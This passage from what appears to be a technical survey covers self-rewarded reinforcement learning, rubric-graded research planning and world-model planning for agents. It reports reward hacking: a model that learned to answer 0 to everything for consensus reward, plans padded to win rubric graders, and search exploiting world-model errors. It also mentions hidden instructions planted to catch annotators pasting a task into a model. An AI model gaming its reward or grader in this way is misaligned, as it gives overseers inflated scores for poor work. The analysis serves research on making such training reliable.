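With β = 1, each round multiplies the majority answer's odds, p/(1 − p), by e, or about 2.7. If its probability starts at 0.40, it rises to 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93.

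The arithmetic is the same whether the most common plan is right or wrong, because the formula doesn't include the correct answer. If 40% of rollouts for the four blocks reach both towers, that share rises to 93% after three rounds. If 40% stop after the first tower and 35% reach both, the incomplete plan rises to 93% and the valid ones fall to 4%.

The theorem states that p converges to 1 under two assumptions:

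- The majority answer stays the same from round to round. This is likely with many rollouts, but a vote among eight can easily change when two answers are close.
- Every update makes real progress towards p′. Actual training takes one small step per round, so it needs many more rounds than the example.

He and colleagues tested both assumptions on four mathematics problems, with 1,024 rollouts per step. The majority answer to each problem started with a share of only 7% to 15%. That answer stayed the same throughout, and after 50 steps its share was at least 98.5%. *Co-RL* (2026) proves that voting in small groups also reinforces the answer the policy currently favours. Tied votes have no effect on average.

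The proof covers only majority voting. He et al. give a less rigorous argument for most confidence-based rewards, but that argument doesn't apply to self-certainty, which would need its own analysis.

Sharpening is hard to reverse, because training can't reward a correct answer that no longer appears in any rollout. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this failure and lists remedies, including checking answers with outside tools, weighting votes by confidence and choosing tasks by difficulty.

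The theorem doesn't explain why accuracy would collapse, though. If the policy converged to the original model's majority answer on each task, it would solve in one attempt every task the original model solved by voting, which would usually be an improvement. The theorem treats each task separately, so it leaves out how training on one task changes the answers to others.

### Gains and collapse in mathematics

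In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. One run used the true answers and another used majority votes among eight rollouts. At first, the majority-vote run matched or beat the other on three sets of contest problems. As training continued, its rollouts agreed with each other more often, but its accuracy fell.

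They then varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the regularisation and the number of rollouts. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline, and even the most stable combination collapsed at about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. The policy collapsed sooner with larger votes, within 180 steps with 32 rollouts per problem and within 220 with 16, while with eight it lasted for a full pass. The default runs had no explicit regularisation, and adding a little delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps.

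Five intrinsic rewards failed in different ways:

| Reward | What scores highly | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| majority vote | the most common answer | slow decline |
| self-certainty | distributions far from uniform | slow decline |
| probability of the whole rollout | a high product of token probabilities | answers became too short |
| average log-probability | probable tokens on average | repetitive text |
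| negative token entropy | little uncertainty at each token | repetitive text |

Rewarding the probability of the whole rollout would be especially bad for planning, because the policy would get a higher reward by stopping early. If each action has a probability of 0.9, a four-action plan scores 0.66, but its first two actions alone score 0.81.

He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using the average log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred. Two answers changed from wrong to right, and one from right to wrong.

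In runs of 600 steps, the model stayed stable with 32 or 128 training problems but collapsed with 512 or more. The results for 32 and 512 problems held across three random seeds. He and colleagues suggest that a small set changes the model's behaviour only locally, while a large one shifts the whole policy. This explanation fits their measurement that the policy trained on 512 problems moved about twice as far from its starting point as the one trained on 32, and it would also account for the collapse, which the theorem does not cover.

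A further experiment used 32 problems on which the majority vote was almost always wrong. Accuracy on two contest sets still rose, so correct votes can't be the only source of the early gains. To explain this, *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the errors on different problems in a batch have a common direction. Errors without one can largely cancel out. A planner's errors may not, because if it always ignores the rule that the hand holds only one block, every task pushes it in the same direction.

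### Other models and subjects

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested both rewards on several models with 1,024 training problems in mathematics or science. Majority voting helped only the models with extra mathematical pretraining. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting, a worse result than He and colleagues found with different models.

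One model trained on science questions improved for a while, then learned to answer 0 to everything. In a question about a sugar solution, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams and then gave 0 as its final answer. Its rollouts all agreed, so they all got the full reward. When the rewards are identical, GRPO has no signal to move the policy away from this answer. The equivalent for a planning agent would be to return an empty plan for every task. Self-play carries a similar risk if nothing filters the invented tasks.

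Rahman and colleagues made majority voting work for a small Llama model that had failed with it before. They continued its pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then trained it to imitate worked solutions to 43,500 problems. Without the extra pretraining, imitating worked solutions brought modest gains. Imitating final solutions without the reasoning didn't make voting work. A planner trained without reference solutions has no worked solutions to imitate in its own domain, but this training could still help if a related domain has them.

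### Asking the model to check its answer

A model can also verify an answer instead of counting how often it occurs. He et al. tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The task is still arithmetic, but as in planning, solutions are hard to find and easy to check. Two small models wrote expressions and then judged whether each expression used the right numbers and reached the target.

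Both models did better with these judgements as the reward than with the average log-probability. Around step 200, the judgements became less accurate as the policy exploited their weaknesses, but their accuracy then recovered, and the true success rate kept rising. The result depended on the model's ability to follow instructions. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned with only one of two checking prompts. A version trained to follow instructions learned with both, and its accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

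For the four blocks, the equivalent would be to have the model check the preconditions of each action in order. A program does this more reliably if the rules are available in a form it can run. If they exist only as a text description, step-by-step verification at least tests the plan against that description, which a vote doesn't.

### Fixing the consensus before training

One way to keep a majority vote from drifting is to hold it once and keep the result. Ni and colleagues did this because a policy that votes on its own latest attempts can settle on answers that are consistent but wrong, such as leaving every photograph uncoloured. For the mazes, they proceeded as follows:

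1. The original model made eight attempts at each training maze. A maze stayed in the set only if one path was more common than any other and occurred at least three times.
2. The model learned to imitate attempts that followed these paths.
3. The improved model voted again, and its chosen paths became fixed targets.
4. Reinforcement learning rewarded new attempts for following the target path exactly. These attempts no longer had a vote.

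The model's single attempts at 270 new mazes were valid 59.1% of the time before training, 66.1% after imitation and 95.6% after reinforcement learning. When reinforcement learning used a reward based on the true maze rules, 98.9% of attempts were valid. A vote among ten attempts by the original model was right for 82.2% of the mazes, which is lower than the trained model's result with single attempts. On mazes larger than any in training, 81% of the trained model's attempts were valid.

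This is the evidence closest to planning, and it is encouraging. But in the main test the mazes had at most six squares per side, and they suited voting unusually well. Paths that at least four of ten attempts followed were valid 90.0% of the time, compared with 24.8% for paths that only one followed. Ni and colleagues also used a small labelled set to choose their voting thresholds. They report no comparison with a moving target, so it is unclear how much fixing the target contributed.

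Fixing the target makes the theorem's first assumption true by design, so training pushes the policy towards the chosen path even if that path is invalid. In most of the remaining failures, all four test attempts fell into the same hole. A reward for agreement can't correct a mistake that all the attempts share, whereas training with the reward based on the maze rules avoided it.

### When the signal is worth using

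Before training, it makes sense to have people judge plans from a sample of tasks to check whether those with more votes are better. This can vary a lot between tasks, even for the same model. In the colouring task, only 64.6% of the pixels coloured in all ten attempts belonged to the right object, so training on that agreement would teach the model many of its own mistakes.

If agreement does track quality, majority voting is worth trying on a small set of tasks, using the clear winners as fixed training targets. The limit of about 128 problems comes from mathematics and one small model, so a planner may need a different limit. Training should stop when an independent judge finds that the plans are getting worse, because the agreement score will probably keep rising. Self-certainty avoids having to compare plans, but it is harder to recommend because the evidence for lasting gains is weak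 even in mathematics.

When there are only a few tasks to solve, voting may be useful without any training. Li and colleagues used majority votes to guide an 8-billion-parameter model during generation, which raised its average score on four benchmarks from 60.6 to 69.3, compared with 66.0 for the same model trained with GRPO. Guided generation took about seven times as long as ordinary generation, but it left the model unchanged, so a wrong vote on one task couldn't affect the next.

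## Grading plans against written criteria

Two good plans for the same research project may have almost no sentences in common, so voting between them is meaningless, and carrying one out can take months. But an experienced researcher can read a plan and point out what it lacks. A rubric, which is a written list of criteria, turns this kind of reading into a reward. A grader, usually a language model, decides which criteria the plan meets.

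### Criteria from finished papers

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, used rubrics to train a model that writes research plans. Their procedure has six steps:

1. A language model reads a published paper and picks out up to three new ideas. For each, it describes the problem that the researchers faced before they had the idea. This description is the goal.
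2. The same model writes 15 criteria that a good plan for the goal must meet. It also summarises the paper's own approach as a reference solution.
3. A second model cuts the criteria to ten and keeps only the best goal from each paper.
4. The planner, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, sees the goal but not the criteria. It writes eight plans of at most 750 words.
5. A frozen copy of the planner, as it was before training, grades each plan with the criteria in front of it.
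6. GRPO trains the planner on these grades.

The grader first lists the plan's weaknesses. For each criterion, it then checks the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as being specific and not taking more effort than necessary. A criterion counts as met only if the grader finds no violation. The reward is

r = (criteria met) / 10 − penalty,

where the penalty is 1 for a plan that is too long or wrongly formatted, and 0 otherwise.

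One goal is to design an automatic system that improves the documentation of software tools for language models. About half of the criteria for this goal repeat its requirements, such as full automation. The others cover things the goal doesn't mention, such as a rule for when to stop revising.

Grading is easier than planning because the grader sees criteria that are hidden from the planner. The planner has to realise that its system needs a stopping rule, while the grader only has to look for one. A model can therefore usefully grade plans that it couldn't have written. If the planner also saw the criteria, it would learn to work through a checklist that no user will supply. However, knowing that a plan needs a stopping rule isn't enough for the grader to judge whether the proposed rule would work.

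### What the experts preferred

For the main evaluation, 25 machine-learning researchers spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 goals, with three researchers per goal. They preferred the trained model's plan to the original model's in 70% of comparisons. All three preferred the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the original model's for 2. The trained model's plans received an average grade of 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the original model's. The researchers rated 84% of the criteria as at least necessary for a good plan.

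The answers to more specific questions were less uniform:

| Which plan is better at this? | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| meeting the requirements | 77.1% |
| likely research outcome | 73.4% |
| soundness | 72.5% |
| clarity about what to do | 43.7% |
| feasibility | 36.4% |

Training made the plans more thorough but harder to carry out.

Experts did not evaluate plans in other fields. Instead, three stronger language models applied the criteria to plans for machine-learning papers, medical papers and recent preprints. Their grades showed relative gains of 12 to 22%, or three to six percentage points. Skills also transferred between fields. A model trained on medical papers improved by 17.5% on the preprints, more than the model trained on preprints did. Goel and colleagues suggest that training teaches what is generally desirable in a research plan.

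The evidence outside machine learning is weaker than these gains suggest. When the same three judges chose the better of two plans without the goal-specific criteria, the trained models won on average only 50% of comparisons on preprints and 53% on medical papers. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4, preferred the untrained model about 70% of the time. In machine learning, its choices had agreed least with the experts' choices, so its vote perhaps deserves less weight.

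### What each part contributed

Goel and colleagues tested variants of the method on a planner with 4 billion parameters. The scores are the percentage of criteria met, as graded by Claude Sonnet 4.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| untrained | 12.0 |
| imitation of the reference solutions | 3.4 |
| full method | 29.7 |
| no goal-specific criteria | 20.9 |
| no general guidelines | 19.8 |
| no filtering of the tasks | 28.8 |
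| added penalty for drifting from the starting model | 23.3 |

The criteria and the guidelines contributed about equally. This comparison favours the full method because the test uses both lists. But the full method also won when judges compared whole plans, with 63% against training on the guidelines alone and 69% against training on the criteria alone. It clearly lost on feasibility in both comparisons.

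The grader's contribution is harder to determine. When the drift penalty was used, the score was 21.7 with a 4-billion-parameter grader and 23.3 with a 30-billion-parameter one, but the second run was also twice as long.

Training the model to imitate the reference solutions worked surprisingly poorly, given that the solutions themselves scored 24.1. The model copied their style, including the first word, but began to miss even requirements that the goal stated explicitly.

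The length limit has no row in the table because Goel and colleagues didn't report a run without it. They introduced it after plans grew much longer in early experiments.

### Why graded plans grow

A planner that can't see the criteria can improve its chances by covering more topics. Suppose each extra topic has a 20% chance of meeting another criterion. Five extra topics then add 0.1 to the reward on average, and the ones that meet no criterion don't lower it. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can turn this small difference into a strong signal. Language models also tend to give longer texts better grades, whatever their content.

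With the penalty, a plan over 750 words can't score above 0. This stops plans from getting longer but leaves an incentive to fit more into the limit, which may partly explain why the experts found the trained plans complicated. The grader was also poor at judging effort. During training, its efficiency scores for the plans rose while Claude Sonnet 4's fell.

### How much still comes from reference solutions

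The planner never copies a plan, but every criterion comes from a paper whose authors had already solved the problem. The grader also sees the reference solution and is told to accept other valid approaches. Removing the reference solution lowered the score only from 21.7 to 20.0, so most of the useful information seems to be in the criteria and guidelines.

The criteria can also include choices specific to one paper. In the documentation example, one criterion requires trial and error that imitates how people learn to use tools. A planner that proposed a better approach would lose a tenth of the reward. The method therefore needs no reference plans for new goals, but it does need a field with a large literature of solved goals.

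If a criterion merely repeats the goal, a planner may be able to meet it by paraphrasing the goal. In *PaperGym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) estimated that 31 to 34% of the criteria in two of Goel and colleagues' data sets could be inferred from the goal alone. They reduced this share to 3.7% in their own data by taking the question from a paper's aims and background, and the reference answer from its method and experimental design. A lower share isn't always better, because some criteria should check whether a plan respects the constraints stated in the goal.

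PaperGym also uses the criteria twice in training. First, a copy of the planner that can see the criteria predicts how to continue the planner's drafts, and the planner learns to match these predictions token by token. Then GRPO trains the planner with the criteria as the reward. The two stages together raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on five benchmarks from 33.7 to 38.6. GRPO alone raised it to 35.9, and imitating the reference answers lowered it to 32.8. A language model did all the scoring. PaperGym didn't train a model on Goel and colleagues' data for comparison, so it is unclear how much the lower overlap matters.

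PaperGym's grader sees the reference answer too. However, Wang and colleagues also tested what happens when the criteria come from the question alone. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters, using only the first stage, and tested it on questions about methods and about experiments:

| Source of the criteria | Methods | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| untrained model | 10.8 | 8.6 |
| question only | 13.2 | 10.2 |
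| question and reference answer | 12.3 | 9.3 |
| both sets, merged | 14.2 | 10.5 |
| both sets, written by a smaller model | 12.2 | 9.3 |

Criteria written without access to an answer produced 70 to 90% of the improvement achieved by criteria written with one. Using a smaller model to write the criteria reduced the improvement more than withholding the answer did. These results are encouraging for fields without published solutions, although they come from one small planner.

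A model can also look up what a good response needs. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a model searches the web for facts, constraints and common mistakes related to a task, then turns them into criteria that a judge can check one at a time. Some criteria prohibit specific errors, such as making a particular false claim. In one version, the model being trained writes its own criteria, trains on them with GRPO, and writes new ones for the next round.

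After the first of three rounds, that model was better at expert reasoning questions but worse at research tasks that required searching. Later rounds recovered much of the loss, and by the third the model did better on the reasoning tests than one trained on criteria from GPT-5. Mei and colleagues didn't test plans, and the uneven first round is a reason for caution, because a model that chooses its own criteria may practise what it is already good at.

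### Self-critique without criteria

The simplest option is to ask a model what is wrong with its own plan, without giving it a list of criteria. Early results were discouraging. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) let GPT-4 revise its plans for 100 Blocksworld problems until it approved one or reached 15 rounds. It solved 55 problems, compared with 40 in a single attempt and 88 when VAL supplied the criticism. GPT-4 had approved 38 of the 45 final plans that were invalid.

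*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) added three tasks: Blocksworld with misleading names, colouring a network so that neighbouring nodes have different colours, and combining four numbers to make 24. The table gives percentages. "With checker" means a program pointed out the first error.

| Task | One attempt | Self-critique | With checker | Valid answers rejected | Invalid answers approved |
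|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 15.5 | 18.6 |
| Renamed Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 | 97.1 | 0.5 |
| Network colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 95.8 | 6.5 |
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 20.7 | 10.4 |

The rate of wrong approvals in Blocksworld is much lower here than the 84% in the 2023 study, probably because the earlier figure covers only final plans. The process stops at the first plan the critic approves, so most of the invalid final plans are ones the critic wrongly approved.

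These error rates imply that if the critic supplied a training reward, it would favour correct plans in Blocksworld, where Youden's index is 0.66. In network colouring the index is −0.02, so the critic would be slightly more likely to reward an incorrect plan than a correct one.

The newest results are much better. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, raised the success rate of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, from 49.8% to 89.3% on Blocksworld. With VAL as the critic instead, the model reached 91.5%. Their critique prompt includes the rules and has the model look up each action's preconditions, check whether they hold, and write down the resulting state.

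They then removed parts of the prompt, using problems with up to seven blocks. The model solved about 56% of these problems on its first attempt.

| Critique prompt | Solved after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| rules and three steps per action | 79.5% |
| three steps, no rules | 74.4% |
| "verify each action", no rules or steps | 64.0% |
| general request to evaluate the plan | 57.5% |

Self-critique was almost useless when the request was general. The 2023 study gave GPT-4 the rules but didn't prescribe how to check a plan, so the checking procedure probably explains much of the difference between the studies. The model also matters, because the smaller Gemma 2 didn't improve on Blocksworld even with the full procedure.

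When self-critique succeeds here, the model is working through a check that a program could run. The method also used reference solutions, because the planning prompt contained 16 example plans. Step-by-step checking has limits too. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) proves that transformers, the networks behind language models, can learn checks that carry over to longer plans in some kinds of domain, but this shouldn't be expected in others.

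A research plan has no preconditions to look up, so written criteria have to provide the structure for grading it. The criteria can also supply knowledge the model lacks, which self-critique can't do, according to *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Most researchers seem to have reached the same conclusion, since almost all new systems in the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) base their critiques on an external signal.

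### Writing criteria and auditing the grader

A good criterion covers one necessary feature that a plausible plan might lack, and a grader can check it from the plan alone. For a house move, these might be:

| Poor criterion | Problem | Better criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The plan is thorough. | rewards length | The plan names a person for every task. |
| The plan hires a removal firm. | only one way to do it | The plan explains how the piano gets downstairs. |
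| The move costs less than €1,000. | not known in advance | The plan lists all expected costs, and they total less than €1,000. |
| The van is booked and the cat has somewhere to stay. | two requirements | one criterion for each |

It makes sense to write more criteria than needed and discard those that overlap, as Goel and colleagues did. At least one criterion should penalise unnecessary work, and a firm word limit should apply from the start.

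Like an executable check, the grader needs to be compared with expert labels before training. It can be useful even if it is much stricter than the experts. In Goel and colleagues' study, the three test judges accepted 29 to 46% of the criteria that experts considered met in the trained model's plans, but only 4 to 11% of those that experts considered unmet, so their verdicts still favoured the better answers. Another useful test is to pad a weak plan with irrelevant detail and see whether its grade rises.

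The planner may also learn to write whatever the grader scores highly, so Goel and colleagues had a stronger model grade plans during training too. After about 120 steps, the original grader's scores kept rising but the stronger model's no longer rose as fast, so they used the planner from step 100.

The experts need some supervision too. After discovering that one annotator in the pilot was using a language model, the researchers hid instructions in the task document to catch anyone who pasted it into a model. They also had the experts compare the plans before seeing the criteria. This order is worth copying because experts who see the criteria first may overlook whatever the criteria leave out.

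## Planning inside a learned model of the environment

Rubrics and executable checks score a plan once it exists. With a world model, an agent can also compare thousands of plans before it acts. A world model is a learned predictor of the state that follows a given state and action. Training one requires no reference plans or rewards, because each prediction can be compared with the state that actually follows. Failed attempts are useful too, since a robot arm that knocks a block off the table still produces an example of what that movement does.

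### Predicting, searching and replanning

The world model in *V-JEPA 2* (2025), a Meta project, has two parts. An encoder E turns a camera image x into an encoding z = E(x), which is a large grid of numbers. A predictor P then estimates the next encoding from the current one and the robot's action. The researchers trained the encoder on video and froze it. For the predictor they used less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings, with no information about what the arm was supposed to do or whether it succeeded. The main loss for one step is

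‖P(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁‖₁,

the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and the actual encoding. If an encoding were just the gripper's position in centimetres, a prediction of (12, 5) for a gripper that ended up at (10, 6) would give a loss of 3. Another loss term feeds the prediction back in as input and scores the result two steps ahead, because a plan needs several predictions in a row.

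If the encoder and predictor train together, they can reach a perfect loss by giving every image the same encoding. Freezing the encoder prevents this. In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained both parts at once and added loss terms that keep the encodings varied. Without the variance term, success in a simple navigation task fell from 98.0% to 13.4%. Training the model to reconstruct the whole image instead gave a success rate of only 26.2%.

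To set a task, the user supplies a photograph of the goal, which the encoder turns into z_g. The cost of a sequence of H actions is its predicted distance from that goal,

C(a₁, …, a_H) = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖₁,

where ẑ_H is the encoding that the model predicts after the last action. Most of the systems below search for a low cost with the cross-entropy method:

1. Draw a few hundred random action sequences.
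2. Predict where each one ends and compute its cost.
3. Keep the best tenth or so, and draw new sequences that resemble them.
4. After several rounds, take the average of the distribution that the search has settled on as the plan.

The agent carries out the first action, takes a new picture and searches again. Replanning corrects small errors before they build up, but it takes time. In Sobal and colleagues' tests on the navigation task, replanning at every step took 16.0 seconds per episode. Replanning every 16 steps took 2.6 seconds and kept 90% of the success rate, while replanning every 32 steps kept only 62%.

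### Exploring where predictors disagree

A world model is only reliable in situations that resemble its training data, so somebody has to decide what the agent should try. Curiosity-driven exploration rewards the agent for reaching states that the model predicts badly. A known weakness is that the agent can keep collecting reward from random events. For example, it can roll a die over and over, because the rolls stay unpredictable.

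*Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) replaces prediction error with the variance among several predictors. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, built this idea into an agent called Plan2Explore. It has K = 5 small predictors that start from different random parameters and see the data in a different order. The reward for taking action a in state s is

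D(s, a) = (1/(K − 1)) · Σₖ (μₖ − μ̄)²,

where μₖ is the prediction of network k and μ̄ is the average prediction. Suppose the five networks predict how many centimetres a block will slide:

| Situation | Predictions | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| familiar push | 9, 10, 10, 10, 11 | 0.5 |
| unfamiliar push | 2, 6, 10, 14, 18 | 40 |

The agent therefore tries the unfamiliar push. With enough data, the networks' predictions converge and the reward disappears. This happens even for the die, because every network ends up predicting the average roll.

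Plan2Explore also trains its exploration policy on imagined sequences inside the world model, so it can head for states several steps away where it expects disagreement. Other curiosity-driven agents usually find out that a state is novel only after reaching it, when it is already a little less novel. Plan2Explore then acts in the environment, adds the new data and retrains everything.

The program receives its task only after exploration, as a reward function. It uses this function to label the stored data, then trains a new policy inside the model without further contact with the environment. On simulated bodies that learn to stand, run or flip from camera images, the resulting policies performed nearly as well as those of Dreamer, a similar agent that had received the task's reward throughout. Data collected for one task was much less useful for other tasks. A Dreamer agent that had gathered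 its data while learning to run forward did no better at running backward than one with randomly collected data, while Plan2Explore could do both. These simulations contain little besides the body, so the results don't show how well the method would work in a cluttered setting such as a kitchen.

### Planning compared with learned policies

Existing recordings of movement can be used to train a world model or to train a goal-reaching policy directly. Sobal and colleagues compared these options on 23 data sets without rewards, testing their world-model planner, PLDM, against five methods that learn a policy. Most of those methods train the policy on goals found by hindsight relabelling or a similar technique.

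The simpler environment has two rooms with a door between them, and the agent must reach a point in the other room within 200 steps. The table gives percentage success rates for data with good coverage and for data in which no recorded path goes through the door.

| Method | What it learns | Good data | No paths through the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCBC | to imitate recorded actions | 86.0 | 8.4 |
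| CRL | which goals are reachable from which states | 89.3 | 14.7 |
| GCIQL | the value of each action for each goal | 93.6 | 22.0 |
| HIQL | the same, with intermediate goals | 96.4 | 26.3 |
| HILP | a space in which distance means number of steps | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| PLDM | a world model for planning | 97.8 | 34.4 |

With good data, there is little reason to prefer a planner. When the data contained no paths through the door, HILP did far better than every other method, including PLDM. PLDM did better when data was scarce, reaching almost 80% success with a few thousand recorded steps instead of three million. It also adapted to a new task without retraining. Reversing the sign of the planning cost was enough to make the agent flee from a pursuer, and it escaped more reliably than the HILP agent.

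The difference is largest in the mazes. Each is a 4 × 4 grid in which 50 to 75% of the cells are open and connected. Each training set contained a million steps of random movement in 5, 10, 20 or 40 layouts, and the test used different layouts. When trained and tested in a single maze, all six methods succeeded at least 97% of the time. On new layouts, PLDM succeeded 98.7% of the time after training on only five mazes, while none of the policies solved the task reliably. HILP's distances, which had worked well in the two rooms, became meaningless in unfamiliar mazes.

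A plausible explanation is that a wall stops the agent in the same way in every maze, while the route to the goal changes. The planner learns the effect of walls and works out the route when it needs one. The network's design may also have helped, because PLDM's maze predictor consists of small filters that apply the same local rule across the whole image, which suits this problem unusually well. All the experiments involved navigation, so the advantage may not carry over to handling objects.

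### Results on robots

V-JEPA 2's planner, V-JEPA 2-AC, controlled robot arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in its training data. The baseline is Octo, a policy that imitates recorded actions. Each figure is the percentage of 20 attempts that succeeded.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| grasp a cup | 15 | 65 |
| grasp a box | 0 | 25 |
| move while holding a cup | 15 | 75 |
| move while holding a box | 70 | 75 |
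| pick up and place a cup | 15 | 80 |
| pick up and place a box | 10 | 65 |

For pick-and-place tasks, the planner received two intermediate photographs as well as the final one, so a person had already divided the task into stages. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, removed the intermediate photographs and trained much larger predictors, with up to 8 billion parameters, on data from 12 kinds of robot. They also tested π₀-FAST and π₀.₅, two policies that follow written instructions. Success rates on a real arm were as follows, in per cent:

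| Model | Goal given as | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀-FAST | text | 22 | 12 | 40 |
| π₀.₅ | text | 5 | 0 | 53 |
| RoboJEPA, 4B | one photograph | 60 | 30 | 21 |
| RoboJEPA, 8B | one photograph | 67 | 50 | 27 |

The policies may have done badly at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in their training data, so this isn't a fair comparison of planning and imitation. The 27% is more informative because it shows that planning a whole pick-and-place movement from one final photograph remains difficult, even for a predictor more than 20 times the size of V-JEPA 2-AC's.

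Planning is difficult partly because the path that looks shortest can be blocked. In a simulated kitchen, Zholus and colleagues put a large appliance between a robot arm and its target, so that moving straight towards the target brings the arm closer at first but then gets it stuck. Predictors trained on chains of only two predictions performed erratically, and a model with 300 million parameters beat one with a billion. With training on chains of ten and sharper images, performance rose steadily with training compute, though models below 300 million parameters still tended to get stuck behind the appliance.

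Other recent systems improve on the V-JEPA planners. *Slot-JEPA* (2026), which represents a scene as separate objects, succeeded in 86.1% of 108 robot-arm cases, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1. Replacing only V-JEPA 2.1's predictor raised its score to 58.3%. *D-JEPA* (2026) adjusts the model to choose better among candidate actions. With the V-JEPA 2-AC planner, it raised success on two physical tasks from 64.0% to 81.0%. The highest scores come from simple simulations. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 100% for moving between two rooms, 98% for pushing a T-shaped block and 87% for manipulating a cube.

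### Why search finds the model's mistakes

A planner picks the sequence with the best predicted result. This may be a good plan, or a bad one whose result the model predicts wrongly. Suppose the training data for the four blocks contains no attempts to stack a block with an empty hand. The model might then predict that "stack A on B, stack C on D" builds both towers in two actions. Any planner that prefers short plans would choose this over the valid four-action plan.

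Such errors can be rare and still decide the outcome. Assume that each bad candidate has a 1% chance of an error that makes it look better than every good plan, and that the errors are independent. Among N bad candidates, the chance of at least one such error is

1 − 0.99ᴺ.

For N = 1,000, this is 99.996%. About ten candidates look better than they should, and the search returns one of them even if there are also fifty good plans in the pool. A more accurate model helps less than one might expect:

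| Bad candidates | Error chance 1% | Error chance 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |

To keep the risk below 5% with 1,000 bad candidates, the chance of error on each one would have to be about 0.005%. Real candidates aren't independent, which can make the problem worse. The cross-entropy method draws new candidates near the previous top scorers, so once a bad candidate scores highly by mistake, the search concentrates around it.

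Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this by carrying out the current plan after every round of the search. On a simulated task with a wall and a door, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost fell throughout. The plan after 30 rounds failed on 52% of the problems that the search had solved at some point.

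Only some planners have this problem. Of thirteen combinations of model, task and search method, seven lost 14% to 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost 8% or less. In the wall task, the cause was an error in the data. The recorded positions changed by only half as much as the images showed, so the model underestimated how far an action moves the agent, and the search exploited this by choosing actions that were too large. Retraining on corrected positions raised success to 82%. The original model's prediction loss, the usual measure of its quality, was normal and did not reveal the error.

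The model's predicted cost didn't help separate failing plans from successful ones either. It did hardly better than guessing, which makes sense because the search had already selected every plan for a low predicted cost.

### Penalties, short horizons and consistency checks

The disagreement that guides exploration can also make planning safer if its sign changes. Sobal and colleagues minimise

predicted distance to the goal + β · disagreement.

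Suppose one sequence has a predicted distance of 2 and a disagreement of 40, and another has a distance of 5 and a disagreement of 0.5. With β = 0.1, their costs are 6 and 5.05, so the planner chooses the second, which has a larger predicted distance but much less disagreement among the predictors. On the wall task, this kind of penalty raised success from 39% to 61%. It works less well if all the predictors make the same mistake, as they may when they learn from the same faulty records.

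Short horizons leave less room for errors to accumulate, and frequent replanning limits the damage from a bad sequence of actions. V-JEPA 2-AC planned only one action at a time in its timed tests, and limited each movement to about 13 cm because larger ones were rare in its data. However, a planner with a short horizon can't find its way around an obstacle without intermediate goals. In tests by Tian and colleagues, restricting actions to the range in the data raised success on the wall task to 52% but lowered it on two other tasks. Stopping the search early gave at most 56% success.

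Their own remedy, the round-trip check, uses a small network to estimate which movement would connect two successive predicted states. If the plan contains a different movement, the planner penalizes the plan. Running the world model forward again would be pointless, since the predicted states came from it. Their models predict one state for every five actions, so the network estimates only the sum of the five. It can't recover their order because different sequences, such as left-right and right-left, can end in the same place.

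The check raised success on the wall task to 76% and on a cube-moving task from 64% to 79%, adding at most 3.1% to planning time. The benefit can shrink when the agent replans. With the standard replanning procedure, success on the wall task rose only from 88% to 89%, though on the cube task it still rose from 70% to 81%. The check brought no significant gain for planners that rarely lost solved problems, and in one such case success fell from 67% to 52%. The losses are therefore worth measuring first, and Tian and colleagues suggest using about 50 separate problems. This is easy in a simulator, but on a real robot it would take 1,500 runs, because a plan for each problem would have to be carried out after each of 30 rounds.

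SAGE, a method from Lu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies*, applies a similar idea to diffusion planners. These generate many complete trajectories by gradually removing noise from random numbers, and a value model then picks the one with the highest expected reward. The winner sometimes goes straight through a wall. SAGE trains a separate predictor f on the recorded data and computes how far the first K steps of each trajectory depart from its predictions:

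E = (1/K) · Σ ‖f(zₖ, aₖ) − zₖ₊₁‖₁.

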